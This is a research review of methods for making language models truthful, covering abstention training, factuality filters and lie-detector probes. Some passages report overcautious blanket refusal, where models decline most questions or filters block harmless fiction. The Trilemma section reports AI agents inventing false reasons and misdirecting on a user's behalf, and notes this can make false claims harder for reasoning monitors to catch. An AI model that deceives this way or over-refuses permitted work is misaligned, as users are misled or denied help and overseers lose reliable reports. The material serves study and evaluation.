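Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels. The model tries a question, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. The penalty rule t / (1 − t) applies here too, except that declining can now earn a reward of its own. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns d and a wrong answer costs w, the model should answer when its probability p of being right is high enough that

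p > (w + d) / (1 + w)

Suppose d = 0, and take five questions on which the model's confidence is 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. At w = 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the model should answer three of them. At w = 9, it should answer only one. At w = 20, even the best question has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so the best policy is to decline all five. In general, blanket refusal is optimal once

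w > (p_max − d) / (1 − p_max)

where p_max is the model's highest confidence on any question.

If a model's confidence doesn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, always declining becomes the better policy at a much lower penalty for wrong answers, w. Such a model that is right 30% of the time loses 0.4 points per answer on average at w = 1, so it scores higher by always declining.

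### TruthRL

*Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), an early paper on training models to decline, found that supervised fine-tuning for honesty often generalised poorly to new questions. Wei and colleagues' TruthRL uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those with a reward above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If a group has two right answers, one refusal and one wrong answer, the average is 0.25, so the refusal becomes less likely. If it has one right answer, one refusal and two wrong answers, the average is −0.25, so the refusal becomes more likely. The model therefore learns to decline when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones.

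Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to help:

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

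Before training, the model got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong, so even the most cautious version gave more right answers than the original. Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 removed about 1 right answer and 7 or 8 wrong ones per 100 questions. Raising it again to 0.5 removed about 6 right answers and fewer than 4 wrong ones. This is close to the expected result, because answers with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.75 are more often right than wrong.

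Without retrieved documents, TruthRL no longer increased the share of right answers. Averaged over four question sets, that share fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, while the share of wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and the model declined almost half the questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, the model declined 76% of the questions and got 8% right and 16% wrong, so it would have scored higher under TruthRL's own reward by declining them all.

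The experiment also shows that supervised abstention training can transfer badly to other tasks. After training on CRAG, Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning declined 91.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%, compared with 83.0% solved by the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also reduced the share solved, to 16.3%, so fine-tuning itself damaged the model's maths, and many of the refusals replaced wrong answers. TruthRL solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%.

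Adding knowledge labels to TruthRL's reward worsened its results on CRAG. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. Their explanation agrees with Zhu and colleagues' second one.

### Loss of detail in long answers

In a long answer, a model can avoid errors by saying less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 if every claim in a long answer had support and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 for lack of detail.

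That penalty is too small to remove the incentive to make fewer claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has no errors 36% of the time, and one with 5 claims has none 77% of the time. Cutting 15 claims raises the expected reward by about 0.41 before the penalty, which is at most 0.2.

Both models did start writing shorter answers. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average number of true and false claims per answer, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracy.

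| Test | True claims, before and after | False claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied document) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact (open factual questions) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, the user gained on both counts. On the other two tests, the model dropped about three true claims for each false one it avoided. The share of LongFact answers without any error rose from 38% to 73%, but this measure doesn't reflect the lost detail. It also counts an answer with no claims as correct, as conformal filters do. The trained Qwen models declined about 30% of the biography questions, which may account for much of the rise in error-free biographies from 5% to 44%.

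Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to preserve detail. The first rewarded an answer when a language model judged it more informative than the original model's answer, ignoring accuracy. The number of claims hardly rose, perhaps because the judge marked down the original answers for their many hallucinations. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. Answers got longer, but their accuracy was the lowest of all the variants on all three tests. Rewarding the number of supported claims might work better, since it wouldn't reward false ones.

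The short-question experiments used rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 10%. Even so, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. MiMo-7B's errors fell sharply in the first 40 training steps as it learned to decline, while its accuracy rose mostly afterwards. A developer who stops training after 40 steps may therefore get a model that has learned most of its caution but gained little accuracy.

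### Refusal that depends on the prompt

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model would decline to answer without being told to. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model no longer recognised any unanswerable questions. They recommend that developers keep such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a product adds before the user's request.

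This result comes from one training setup, and others might produce a more general habit of declining. But if it is typical, a developer can train a model to decline, see good test results, and then lose the whole effect by shortening the prompt. The dependence on the instruction might also be useful, because a product could leave it out for users who prefer a guess.

### Errors held with high confidence

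Training a model to decline and instructing it to decline both rely on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied exceptions to this pattern in *Delusions of Large Language Models*. They call a wrong answer a delusion if the model is more confident in it than it is, on average, in right answers. They measured confidence from token probabilities, from agreement among repeated answers, and from the model's own ratings.

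These errors are common, although their share of all errors depends heavily on the measure. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, delusions made up between 20% and 69% of errors. When Xu and colleagues combined three measures, the share was 17% for that model and 44% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model made fewer errors overall, but it gave confident wrong answers to 7.7% of the questions, compared with 4.8% for the smaller one.

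Xu and colleagues then tried prompts that asked for different degrees of honesty. With every prompt, the models declined less often on questions that produced delusions than on those that produced ordinary errors. Fine-tuning the models to answer "I don't know" left the same gap. When asked to reconsider, the models were more likely to repeat a delusion than an ordinary error. A confidence threshold high enough to catch every delusion would also block every right answer with below-average confidence.

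Outside checks worked better, but their effects on correct answers varied widely. Before any check, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.3% of questions correctly and 28.8% incorrectly. When the system kept an answer only if three other models all supported it, wrong answers fell to 2.7%, but right answers fell to 31.1%. Requiring support from only one model left 58.8% right and 12.0% wrong. Giving the model 20 relevant passages raised right answers to 88.2% and cut wrong ones to 9.5%. Retrieval is much better where good sources exist, because it supplies the missing fact rather than only suppressing the guess.

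### An honesty instruction for agents

Declining can also stop a larger task from getting done. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested this with AI agents that staff a project on behalf of employees in a simulated company. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take different tickets, and one ticket means working with Bob, who has harassed both of them. In private messages, they say they want to avoid Bob and keep the reason secret. Another agent keeps asking for reasons. Each data scientist's agent can invent a reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or give in and accept the ticket with Bob.

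In the main test, seven open-weight models produced 140 such agents, 135 of which tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other ticket. Another 66 misdirected by offering a true but irrelevant fact as the reason. The other 28 didn't deceive, mostly because they declined to explain. In most runs neither agent gave in, so only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tickets properly staffed.

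Confidentiality instructions made agents less likely to reveal the secret but more likely to deceive. The share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob fell from 71% with no such instruction to 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strong one. The share that didn't deceive fell from 38% with no instruction to 20% with the moderate one and 21% with the strong one.

Taraz and colleagues then took the version with strong confidentiality and added an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf. They tested it on five of the models, with 100 agents in each condition.

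| Agents out of 100 | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Made a false claim | 30 | 28 |
| Made a false claim without first acknowledging it as false | 9 | 16 |
| Misdirected | 34 | 38 |
| Did not deceive | 23 | 26 |
| Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | 2 | 3 |
| Sought the ticket with Bob | 13 | 8 |

The instruction barely changed honesty or confidentiality. The clearest difference was that agents less often acknowledged in their written reasoning that a claim was false before making it. Taraz and colleagues suggest that the instruction may lead agents to skip doubting a claim, though they call the effect small. If they are right, the instruction could also make false claims harder to catch by monitoring the agents' reasoning.

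Taraz and colleagues give no completion rate for this comparison. Slightly fewer agents sought the ticket with Bob, which would, if anything, make full staffing less likely, but the difference is too small to rely on. The experiment uses only one scenario, designed so that no option satisfies every demand. An honesty instruction might work better where telling the truth disadvantages the user less.

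## Experiments on fiction, hypotheticals and role-play

The experiments so far have mostly used questions with factual answers, where a false sentence is almost always a mistake. In stories, thought experiments and role-play, false sentences are often part of what the user asked for, so a constraint that suppresses them can make the answer worse without protecting anyone.

### Why fiction is not lying

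The philosopher John Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared a political report in the *New York Times* with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch. The reporter makes assertions, and four rules apply to each one:

- She commits herself to its truth.
- She must be able to give evidence or reasons for it.
- It must not already be obvious to both her and the reader.
- She commits herself to believing it.

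Someone who breaks the last rule is lying. Murdoch's novel opens with a lieutenant in a Dublin garden in April 1916, but none of the rules apply to Murdoch, regardless of whether the lieutenant existed or she thought he did. In Searle's account, she is pretending to make assertions, with no more intent to deceive than someone playing charades.

A novelist's words keep their ordinary meanings, but a convention she shares with her readers suspends the usual commitments of assertion. Searle notes that anyone who didn't understand this convention would take fiction for lying. A factuality classifier that scores one sentence at a time doesn't account for the convention either, so it can mistake fiction for false claims.

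Searle also argues that nothing in the wording marks a text as fiction, so the classifier needs information from outside the sentence. A novel can still contain real commitments, which Searle identifies by asking what would count as a mistake. Arthur Conan Doyle would have made a mistake if he had sent Holmes and Watson from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, but not by inventing Dr Watson. Some sentences in novels are sincere assertions, such as Tolstoy's remark about happy families at the start of *Anna Karenina*.

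For Searle, the author's intentions decide whether a text is fiction. This test is hard to apply to language models, because people disagree about whether models have intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) says that accounts based on the reader's role are now standard. In Kendall Walton's version, a text is fiction if its function is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe, as a tree stump can serve as a bear. This is easier to apply to a chatbot, because a request for a story usually makes the game clear to both sides.

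A model that writes fiction also has to keep track of what is true inside the story. The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed this analysis:

The statement "In story f, A" is true if A is true in the worlds most like ours among those where someone tells f as known fact.

The Holmes stories don't need to mention that Holmes has lungs, because he has them in every such world. Lewis's second version replaces "our world" with the world as the story's original community believed it to be.

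### A doctor in 1905

Suppose a user asks for a scene from 1905 in which a doctor prescribes radium water for gout. The model writes: "Dr Amsel held the bottle up to the lamp. 'Radium water,' he said. 'A glass each morning, and your gout will be gone by Easter.' Mrs Lind thanked him and drank the first glass on the spot."

A claim filter that ignores the fictional frame gives the claim that radium water cures gout a very low score and deletes the doctor's speech, so the scene no longer shows why Mrs Lind thanks him. A refusal trigger blocks the whole scene. If the rule allows hedged claims, the doctor may tell his patient that there is no good evidence for the treatment and that radium is dangerous, which defeats the purpose of the scene.

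| Text | As a plain claim | In context |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor tells Mrs Lind that radium water cures gout | False | Acceptable, as a pretended assertion |
| The doctor treats another patient's infection with penicillin | True that penicillin treats infections | A mistake, since penicillin dates from 1928 |
| The user then asks whether radium water really works, and the model replies that it cures gout | False | A false sincere assertion |

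A classifier that ignores the frame gets the first two rows wrong. The first and third rows contain the same claim but require opposite decisions, so a classifier that scores only the claim will get one of them wrong.

To do better, the system has to identify whether the doctor, the narrator or the model itself is speaking. It must also detect when the story stops, which may happen mid-conversation and without announcement.

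A system writing the scene also needs the facts about radium. If the scene doesn't reveal whether the treatment works, Lewis's first version implies that radium is as harmful in the story as in reality, so Mrs Lind may well fall ill in the next chapter. His second version gives the same result for a modern author, but in a story from a community that trusted radium water, she might recover. Factual knowledge is therefore useful for writing fiction, and the harm comes from a rule that checks every sentence against the facts as if the sentence were a sincere assertion.

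One fictional frame can also contain another. If Dr Amsel knows that the water is worthless, he is lying inside the story. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discusses a song whose singer pretends to be Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts and lies about his skills. Lewis admits that he can't say exactly how pretending to pretend differs from simply pretending. Listeners understand the song anyway, but a developer writing the distinction into a fixed rule would have no accepted definition to use.

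### Creativity under three methods

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, used creative tasks to test three methods for reducing hallucination. The first, DoLa, contrasts the model's layers. The second, retrieval, adds relevant passages to the prompt. In the third, chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them, and then writes a final version. The researchers expected all three methods to make models less creative.

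One study distinguished convergent creativity (solving a problem within its constraints) from divergent creativity (producing varied or unusual ideas) and measured both on two benchmarks.

NeoCoder has 199 programming problems with a growing list of banned techniques. Its divergent score is the share of techniques in a model's program that don't appear in any of about 30 human solutions. A program that uses five techniques, one of them new, scores 20% whether or not it works.

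CS4 asks for stories that meet between 7 and 39 requirements. Its diversity score takes all the two-word sequences in a story, finds the share that are distinct, does the same for three-word and four-word sequences, and multiplies the results. Shares of 80%, 95% and 99% give

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.75

The coding tests used five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the story tests used three with up to 8 billion. The table gives the range of changes in divergent creativity, compared with the same model without the method.

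| Method | Coding | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3% | −8% to −2% |

LLaMA 1B, the smallest model, had both the largest gain and the largest loss. Convergent creativity barely changed under any method, so the stories stayed about as coherent and met about as many requirements as before.

These effects are small. An 8% loss would lower the example score from 0.75 to 0.69. The score is the product of three parts, so a fall of less than 3% in each would be enough to cause that loss. Factual-nucleus sampling reduced diversity far more in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Banerjee and colleagues treat retrieval's changes, which ranged from −5% to +3%, as no real effect, and most of DoLa's changes are within that range. The better evidence against DoLa is that diversity fell in all three models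 that wrote stories.

The measures also capture only part of what readers consider creative. Diversity scores rise with varied wording, even in a dull story, and fall when a story repeats a line for effect.

Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure hallucination, so we can't compare each method's gain in accuracy with its effect on creativity. DoLa may have improved accuracy only slightly, since Da Silva and colleagues found almost no benefit from it on several newer models. Retrieval might have had more effect with better sources. The coding problems were written as short stories, and the tutorials and documentation used for retrieval often didn't contain the idea needed to solve them.

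Banerjee and colleagues suspect that DoLa suppresses useful signals in early layers. In their tests, activations in early layers predicted creative programs better than those in later layers. They then changed DoLa to strengthen the five layers most closely linked to creativity and weaken the five least linked. Divergent creativity rose in LLaMA and Qwen models without a loss of convergent creativity. They left open whether this version still makes answers more factual.

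### Shared components and directions

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for a link between creativity and hallucination inside two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They disabled one component at a time by fixing its output at an average value. Each component was either an attention head or a quarter of one of the blocks that process each token separately.

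For each component, the study measured how much less creative the model's stories became on two benchmarks. One was CS4, with GPT-4 as the judge. The other asks for a story of at most five sentences from three cue words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and rules out the obvious plot about filling a car. Its surprise score measures how far the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next. The study combined the component rankings from both benchmarks and kept the ten components in each model that affected creativity most.

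They then disabled these components while the models answered factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For several of them, this raised accuracy by more than disabling almost any of 200 randomly chosen components did. With one attention head disabled, for example, Llama correctly named the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars* as Jabba the Hutt instead of Greedo. General damage or shorter answers probably don't explain the gains, because the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before and their answers were about as long.

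However, Glazer and colleagues show only the components, out of ten, that beat the random control. If beating it meant scoring in the top 5% of random components, a set of ten ordinary components would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one that did so by luck on a given test. The gains shown are far enough outside the random range that luck alone is unlikely to explain them. But they overstate the effect of a typical creativity-linked component, and an average over all ten would be fairer.

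In the second experiment, Glazer and colleagues used steering. They subtracted the average activations for ordinary stories from those for creative stories with the same cue words, then added the resulting creativity direction at different strengths. Negative strengths push the model away from creativity.

| Strength | Llama accuracy | Llama surprise | Qwen accuracy | Qwen surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
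| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

At a steering strength of −2, both models gained 4 or 5 percentage points of accuracy on TriviaQA and lost about a quarter of their surprise score. At −1, Qwen had most of its accuracy gain but only a third of the loss in surprise. Llama's results were less orderly. At −1.5, its surprise score had fallen by 29% with no change in accuracy. A developer would therefore have to test each model to find the right strength.

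Surprise is also an imperfect measure of creativity, because a story that jumps between unrelated subjects can score well.

Developers are more likely to steer models towards factuality than away from creativity, so Glazer and colleagues' third comparison is the most relevant to truthfulness constraints. They built a factuality direction from correct and incorrect trivia answers and tested it on two other creative tasks. The only noticeable loss was in Qwen's score for listing unrelated words, which fell from 68.1 to 60.7. Llama's score for thinking of unusual uses for objects fell from 19.3 to 18.3, and the other two scores fell by about 1%.

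The creativity direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama to the direction from correct to hallucinated answers. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For comparison, the creativity direction's similarity to a direction from negative to positive film reviews was −0.46 in Qwen and −0.07 in Llama. The Qwen figure shows that directions for different subjects can overlap without an obvious reason. Creative stories and wrong answers may also share something simpler than imagination, such as less predictable words.

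### Whether accuracy has to cost creativity

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is part of how these models work, yet chain-of-verification mostly increased divergent creativity. The two results are compatible. If creative writing and hallucination use some of the same components, steering or disabling those components will affect both. Chain-of-verification leaves the components unchanged but gives the model more text to read and a second chance to write, and the extra questions may prompt new ideas. Banerjee and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, so any second draft might have worked as well.

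Even steering may not have to reduce creativity as much as it did. A cosine of 0.7 means that the two directions are about 45 degrees apart, so they only partly overlap. A developer could remove the creative part from the factuality direction before using it, although this would probably also remove some of the gain in accuracy.

The evidence therefore suggests that some methods of reducing hallucination also reduce creativity, but gives little reason to think that all of them must. The creative gains from chain-of-verification don't prove that it can improve accuracy and creativity on the same task, because a model checking a story may check only whether the plot is consistent, not whether any facts are correct.

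Developers can avoid much of the problem by not steering the model when a user asks for a story. Glazer and colleagues mention this kind of separation between factual and creative modes as a way forward. It depends on recognising the request correctly, but a request is usually easier to classify than a single sentence from the middle of a scene.

Neither study tested a claim filter or refusal trigger on a story. Those constraints would do the most damage to the radium scene because they remove sentences or whole answers, so the changes of a few percent reported here can't be used to predict their effects.

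### Reasoning from false premises

To answer a hypothetical, a model has to accept something false and work out what would follow. For example, a user might ask which continent Marie Curie would have been born on if she had been born in Brazil. To reach the right answer, South America, the model has to set aside the fact that she was born in Warsaw while still using the fact that Brazil is in South America.

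*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that models generally struggle with such problems. They often ignore the premise and rely only on what they learned in training, which in the example would give the answer "Europe". Simple fine-tuning was an unreliable fix and often damaged the model's stored knowledge.

Models have similar trouble with logic puzzles that have false premises. For example, the argument "All birds can fly, all pigs are birds, so all pigs can fly" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though both premises are false. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports that models judge validity less accurately for such arguments than for arguments with the same structure and believable premises.

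Some failures have nothing to do with stored facts. *CounterBench* (2025) contains about 1,200 what-if questions with formal causal rules and, in some versions, nonsense names. Most models did about as well as random guessing, probably because the reasoning was hard. Guiding them through repeated steps and letting them backtrack improved the results considerably. Models have become much better at reasoning since early 2025, so scores near chance may no longer be typical. But *The Illusion of What If* (2026), citing experiments from 2025, still describes falling back on real-world assumptions as a common failure. It also points out that most tests check a single final answer, so open-ended questions with several plausible outcomes are largely unexamined.

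A truthfulness constraint could make this failure worse. "Marie Curie was born in South America" is false as a plain claim, so a filter that ignores the premise would block the right answer and let "Europe" through. In the argument about pigs, it would delete all three lines. The user may never notice the Curie error, because a model that silently answers the factual question looks helpful and accurate.

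These studies measure how well models reason but don't test truthfulness constraints, so they can't show how many errors a constraint would add. A useful experiment would give one model the same hypotheticals with and without DoLa, steering and a claim filter. It would need separate counts of ignored premises and refusals, since a developer would fix them differently.

### Truth signals during role-play

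Some constraints use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether a statement is true. Role-play is a difficult test for probes. A probe will flag a character's false beliefs if the truth signal stays the same while the model plays the character, but it may miss them if the signal shifts to match what the character believes.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They tested false statements that people of the period believed, for example that an invisible aether carries light waves. Their scale runs from 0, the model's average score for false statements, to 1, its average score for true ones.

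When a prompt or light fine-tuning created the character, the model played the role convincingly, but its truth signal barely changed. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers raised the score of the character's beliefs by 0.05. When someone challenged a belief, the model stood by it only 14% of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character. More thorough character training raised the score by 0.12, and that model stood by the beliefs 62% of the time. A company that trains a permanent character into its product may therefore need to recheck its truth probes afterwards.

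Sturgeon and colleagues presented the false statements as if a user had written them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues used false answers that the models had generated themselves. Their 15 characters include a medieval physician, a flat-earther and a British wizard, and their data set has 8,916 responses from three models.

The table shows how well several probes separated true answers from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the first test, the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character, so a probe could score well from differences between the prompts alone. In the second, true and false answers both came after the character's prompt.

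| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first two probes did worse than chance on the second test. Von Klinski and colleagues traced part of the problem to obedience. In one check, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answer in the right format higher most of the time. Role-play creates the same conflict between following instructions and being correct, because a model told to play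 a medieval physician has to give false answers to comply.

Their own probe, in the last row, avoids much of this because its training examples include instructions to give a wrong answer. It did worst on fictional characters, such as the wizard. The obedience explanation is also incomplete. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three checks for misleading cues, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

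If a developer connected the "Did you lie?" probe to a refusal trigger, the trigger would tend to allow Dr Amsel's claim about radium water and block a correction of it. The best probe would usually flag the claim, so it would detect falsehoods better but also ruin the scene more often.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model normally says as a helpful assistant. The doctor's line is a lie by that definition but not by Searle's. They chose it for safety reasons, because a false statement can mislead users whatever the model's internal reason for making it. The definition makes sense when a chatbot slips into a persona and gives someone harmful advice, but much less sense when a novelist has asked for a character who is a mistaken doctor. No improvement to the probe would let it distinguish the two cases.

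*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an experiment that replayed existing conversations, including one about chakras, to a Gemma model. The model's internal signals of factuality could change dramatically during a conversation, although they stayed fairly steady for generic questions. A probe of these signals that works on the first message may therefore be unreliable later, and testing it with generic questions might not reveal the problem.

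### Misinformation inside a story

People could use a fictional frame to get around a truthfulness constraint. A story can also mislead readers unintentionally. Lewis points out that an author and readers may both understand a story's general facts to be real, but the author may be mistaken or dishonest about them. Readers who have already seen misleading evidence may believe a falsehood as soon as they read it in a story.

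García-Carpintero (2019) argues in *Assertions in Fictions* that works of fiction can make assertions indirectly, much as a speaker can imply something without stating it. For example, a novel in which every vaccinated character falls ill could amount to a claim about vaccines. A filter that checks one sentence at a time may miss that claim, because there are no facts to check about an invented person's health.

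Someone can also remove the fictional frame after the text is written. In 1980 the *Washington Post* published "Jimmy's World", an article by Janet Cooke, who had made up much of it. It won a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned. Similarly, someone could ask a model for a "story" in the voice of a patient who says radium water cured them, and then post it as a real testimonial.

A system can judge both the fictional frame and the likely use of the text. If a doctor recommends radium water in a scene set in 1905, readers can tell from the date and setting that the advice is suspect, and the plot needs the doctor to be wrong. A request for fifty realistic patient reviews of radium water, with no plot and no sign that they are invented, looks like advertising even if the user calls it fiction. A sensible system could write the scene and decline the reviews, although both make the same false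 medical claim.

Such judgements will sometimes be wrong, because the model can't check where its text ends up. A developer may reasonably be stricter about false claims that readers could act on today, such as bad advice about a common medicine. But a constraint that blocks false statements even in fiction would block the harmless scene along with the fake reviews, and exempting anything labelled a "story" would allow the fake reviews too.

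## Inability and unwillingness in honest systems

A system that writes the 1905 radium scene but declines to write the fake reviews can produce false medical claims, and withholds them only when they would mislead someone. A system with a strict filter writes neither. Both may respond to a request for the reviews with "I can't help with that", so the user can't tell from the wording why they didn't get the reviews or what would change that.

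### Four reasons for a missing answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a retired doctor's phone number. The model may never have seen the number. It may have the number in a document but decline to share it because the doctor is a private person. Or it may write the number, and a separate program that looks for phone numbers may then delete the reply.

A system that can't form false sentences is so far mostly hypothetical. It could give the doctor's real number, but it would produce nothing if a novelist asked it to state an invented number for a character.

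| Situation | What would change the behaviour | What the missing answer tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Information, such as a directory to search | Another source may have the answer |
| The model has the knowledge but declines | A good reason, or permission from someone with authority | The answer may exist, but a rule or judgement counts against giving it |
| An outside filter blocks the answer | Removing the filter, or wording that it misses | Something in the text set off the filter |
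| The system can't form false sentences | Only rebuilding the system | The sentence is false, or the system couldn't establish that it is true |

Reasons can change a model's response only when it is unwilling to answer rather than unable, and even then they must come from someone with enough authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Context alone can override the lowest level, guidelines. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Rules at the highest level, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks, hold whatever the user or developer says. A user can't change such a refusal by giving reasons, just as they couldn't change an inability, even though the model has the knowledge.

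An outside filter gives the user the least information, because the model may have been able and willing to answer. Such a filter seems to have stopped ChatGPT from writing certain people's names. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. In about 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request, and they received an error message instead of a reply from the model.

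A system that couldn't form false sentences would be an excellent fact-checker, because a user could test any claim by asking the system to repeat it. Nobody has built one for general knowledge, since it would need a perfect test of truth. A developer who uses a factuality classifier instead gets a system that can't form sentences with low scores, including many that are obscure but true. A user who took the system's failure to repeat a claim as proof that the claim was false would often be wrong.

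### Recognising a familiar name

Even "I don't know" may be a model's default response rather than the result of looking for a fact and failing to find it. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude found that declining is the default and that features for familiar names switch it off. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, or suppressed those for declining, Claude stopped declining a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, and said quite consistently that he plays chess.

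This kind of experiment can distinguish lack of knowledge from unwillingness. If the model answers correctly when its refusal is suppressed, it had the knowledge. If it makes something up, as Claude did about Batkin, it probably didn't.

A cruder version is to tell the model to guess. When Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, it correctly answered only about one in eleven of the questions it had refused, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Most of the refusals were therefore on questions the model could not answer.

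The signal for familiar names can lead Claude to invent facts about people when it has learned only their names. The signal may also lead it to withhold the one fact it has learned about someone whose name it barely recognises. Giving Claude a reliable biography would fix both problems, while strengthening the signal alone would only make it more likely to guess.

### One direction for two kinds of refusal

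Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety have different grounds, but they may share machinery inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested this with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In their worked example, all four ask how to find a phone number:

- Knowledge refusal: the number of Zane Carter, a character in a novel.
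- Knowledge control: the number of the Library of Congress.
- Safety refusal: the number of Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's apartment building.
- Safety control: the number of the building's management office.

Son and colleagues used three open models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and a version of each that they had trained further to refuse in both situations. They kept a set of prompts only if all six models refused the two refusal prompts and answered the two controls. The results therefore describe clear cases and may not hold for borderline ones.

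For each kind of refusal, they recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, subtracted those for the matching control, and averaged the differences:

knowledge direction = average of (knowledge refusal − knowledge control)

safety direction = average of (safety refusal − safety control)

At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models, an angle of about 37 to 46 degrees. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, gave similar results.

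Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part, along the line halfway between the two, and a part specific to that kind of refusal. The shared part was 0.92 to 0.95 of the whole direction's length. This adds no evidence of a common mechanism beyond the cosine similarity, because it follows from the angle between the directions. For a cosine similarity of 0.70, the shared part must be √((1 + 0.70) / 2) ≈ 0.92 of the length.

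In a second test, Son and colleagues trained a probe to separate safety refusals from their controls and tested it on the knowledge prompts, then did the same in reverse. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for the three original models.

| Model | Safety probe on safety prompts | Safety probe on knowledge prompts | Knowledge probe on knowledge prompts | Knowledge probe on safety prompts |
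|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Gemma | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

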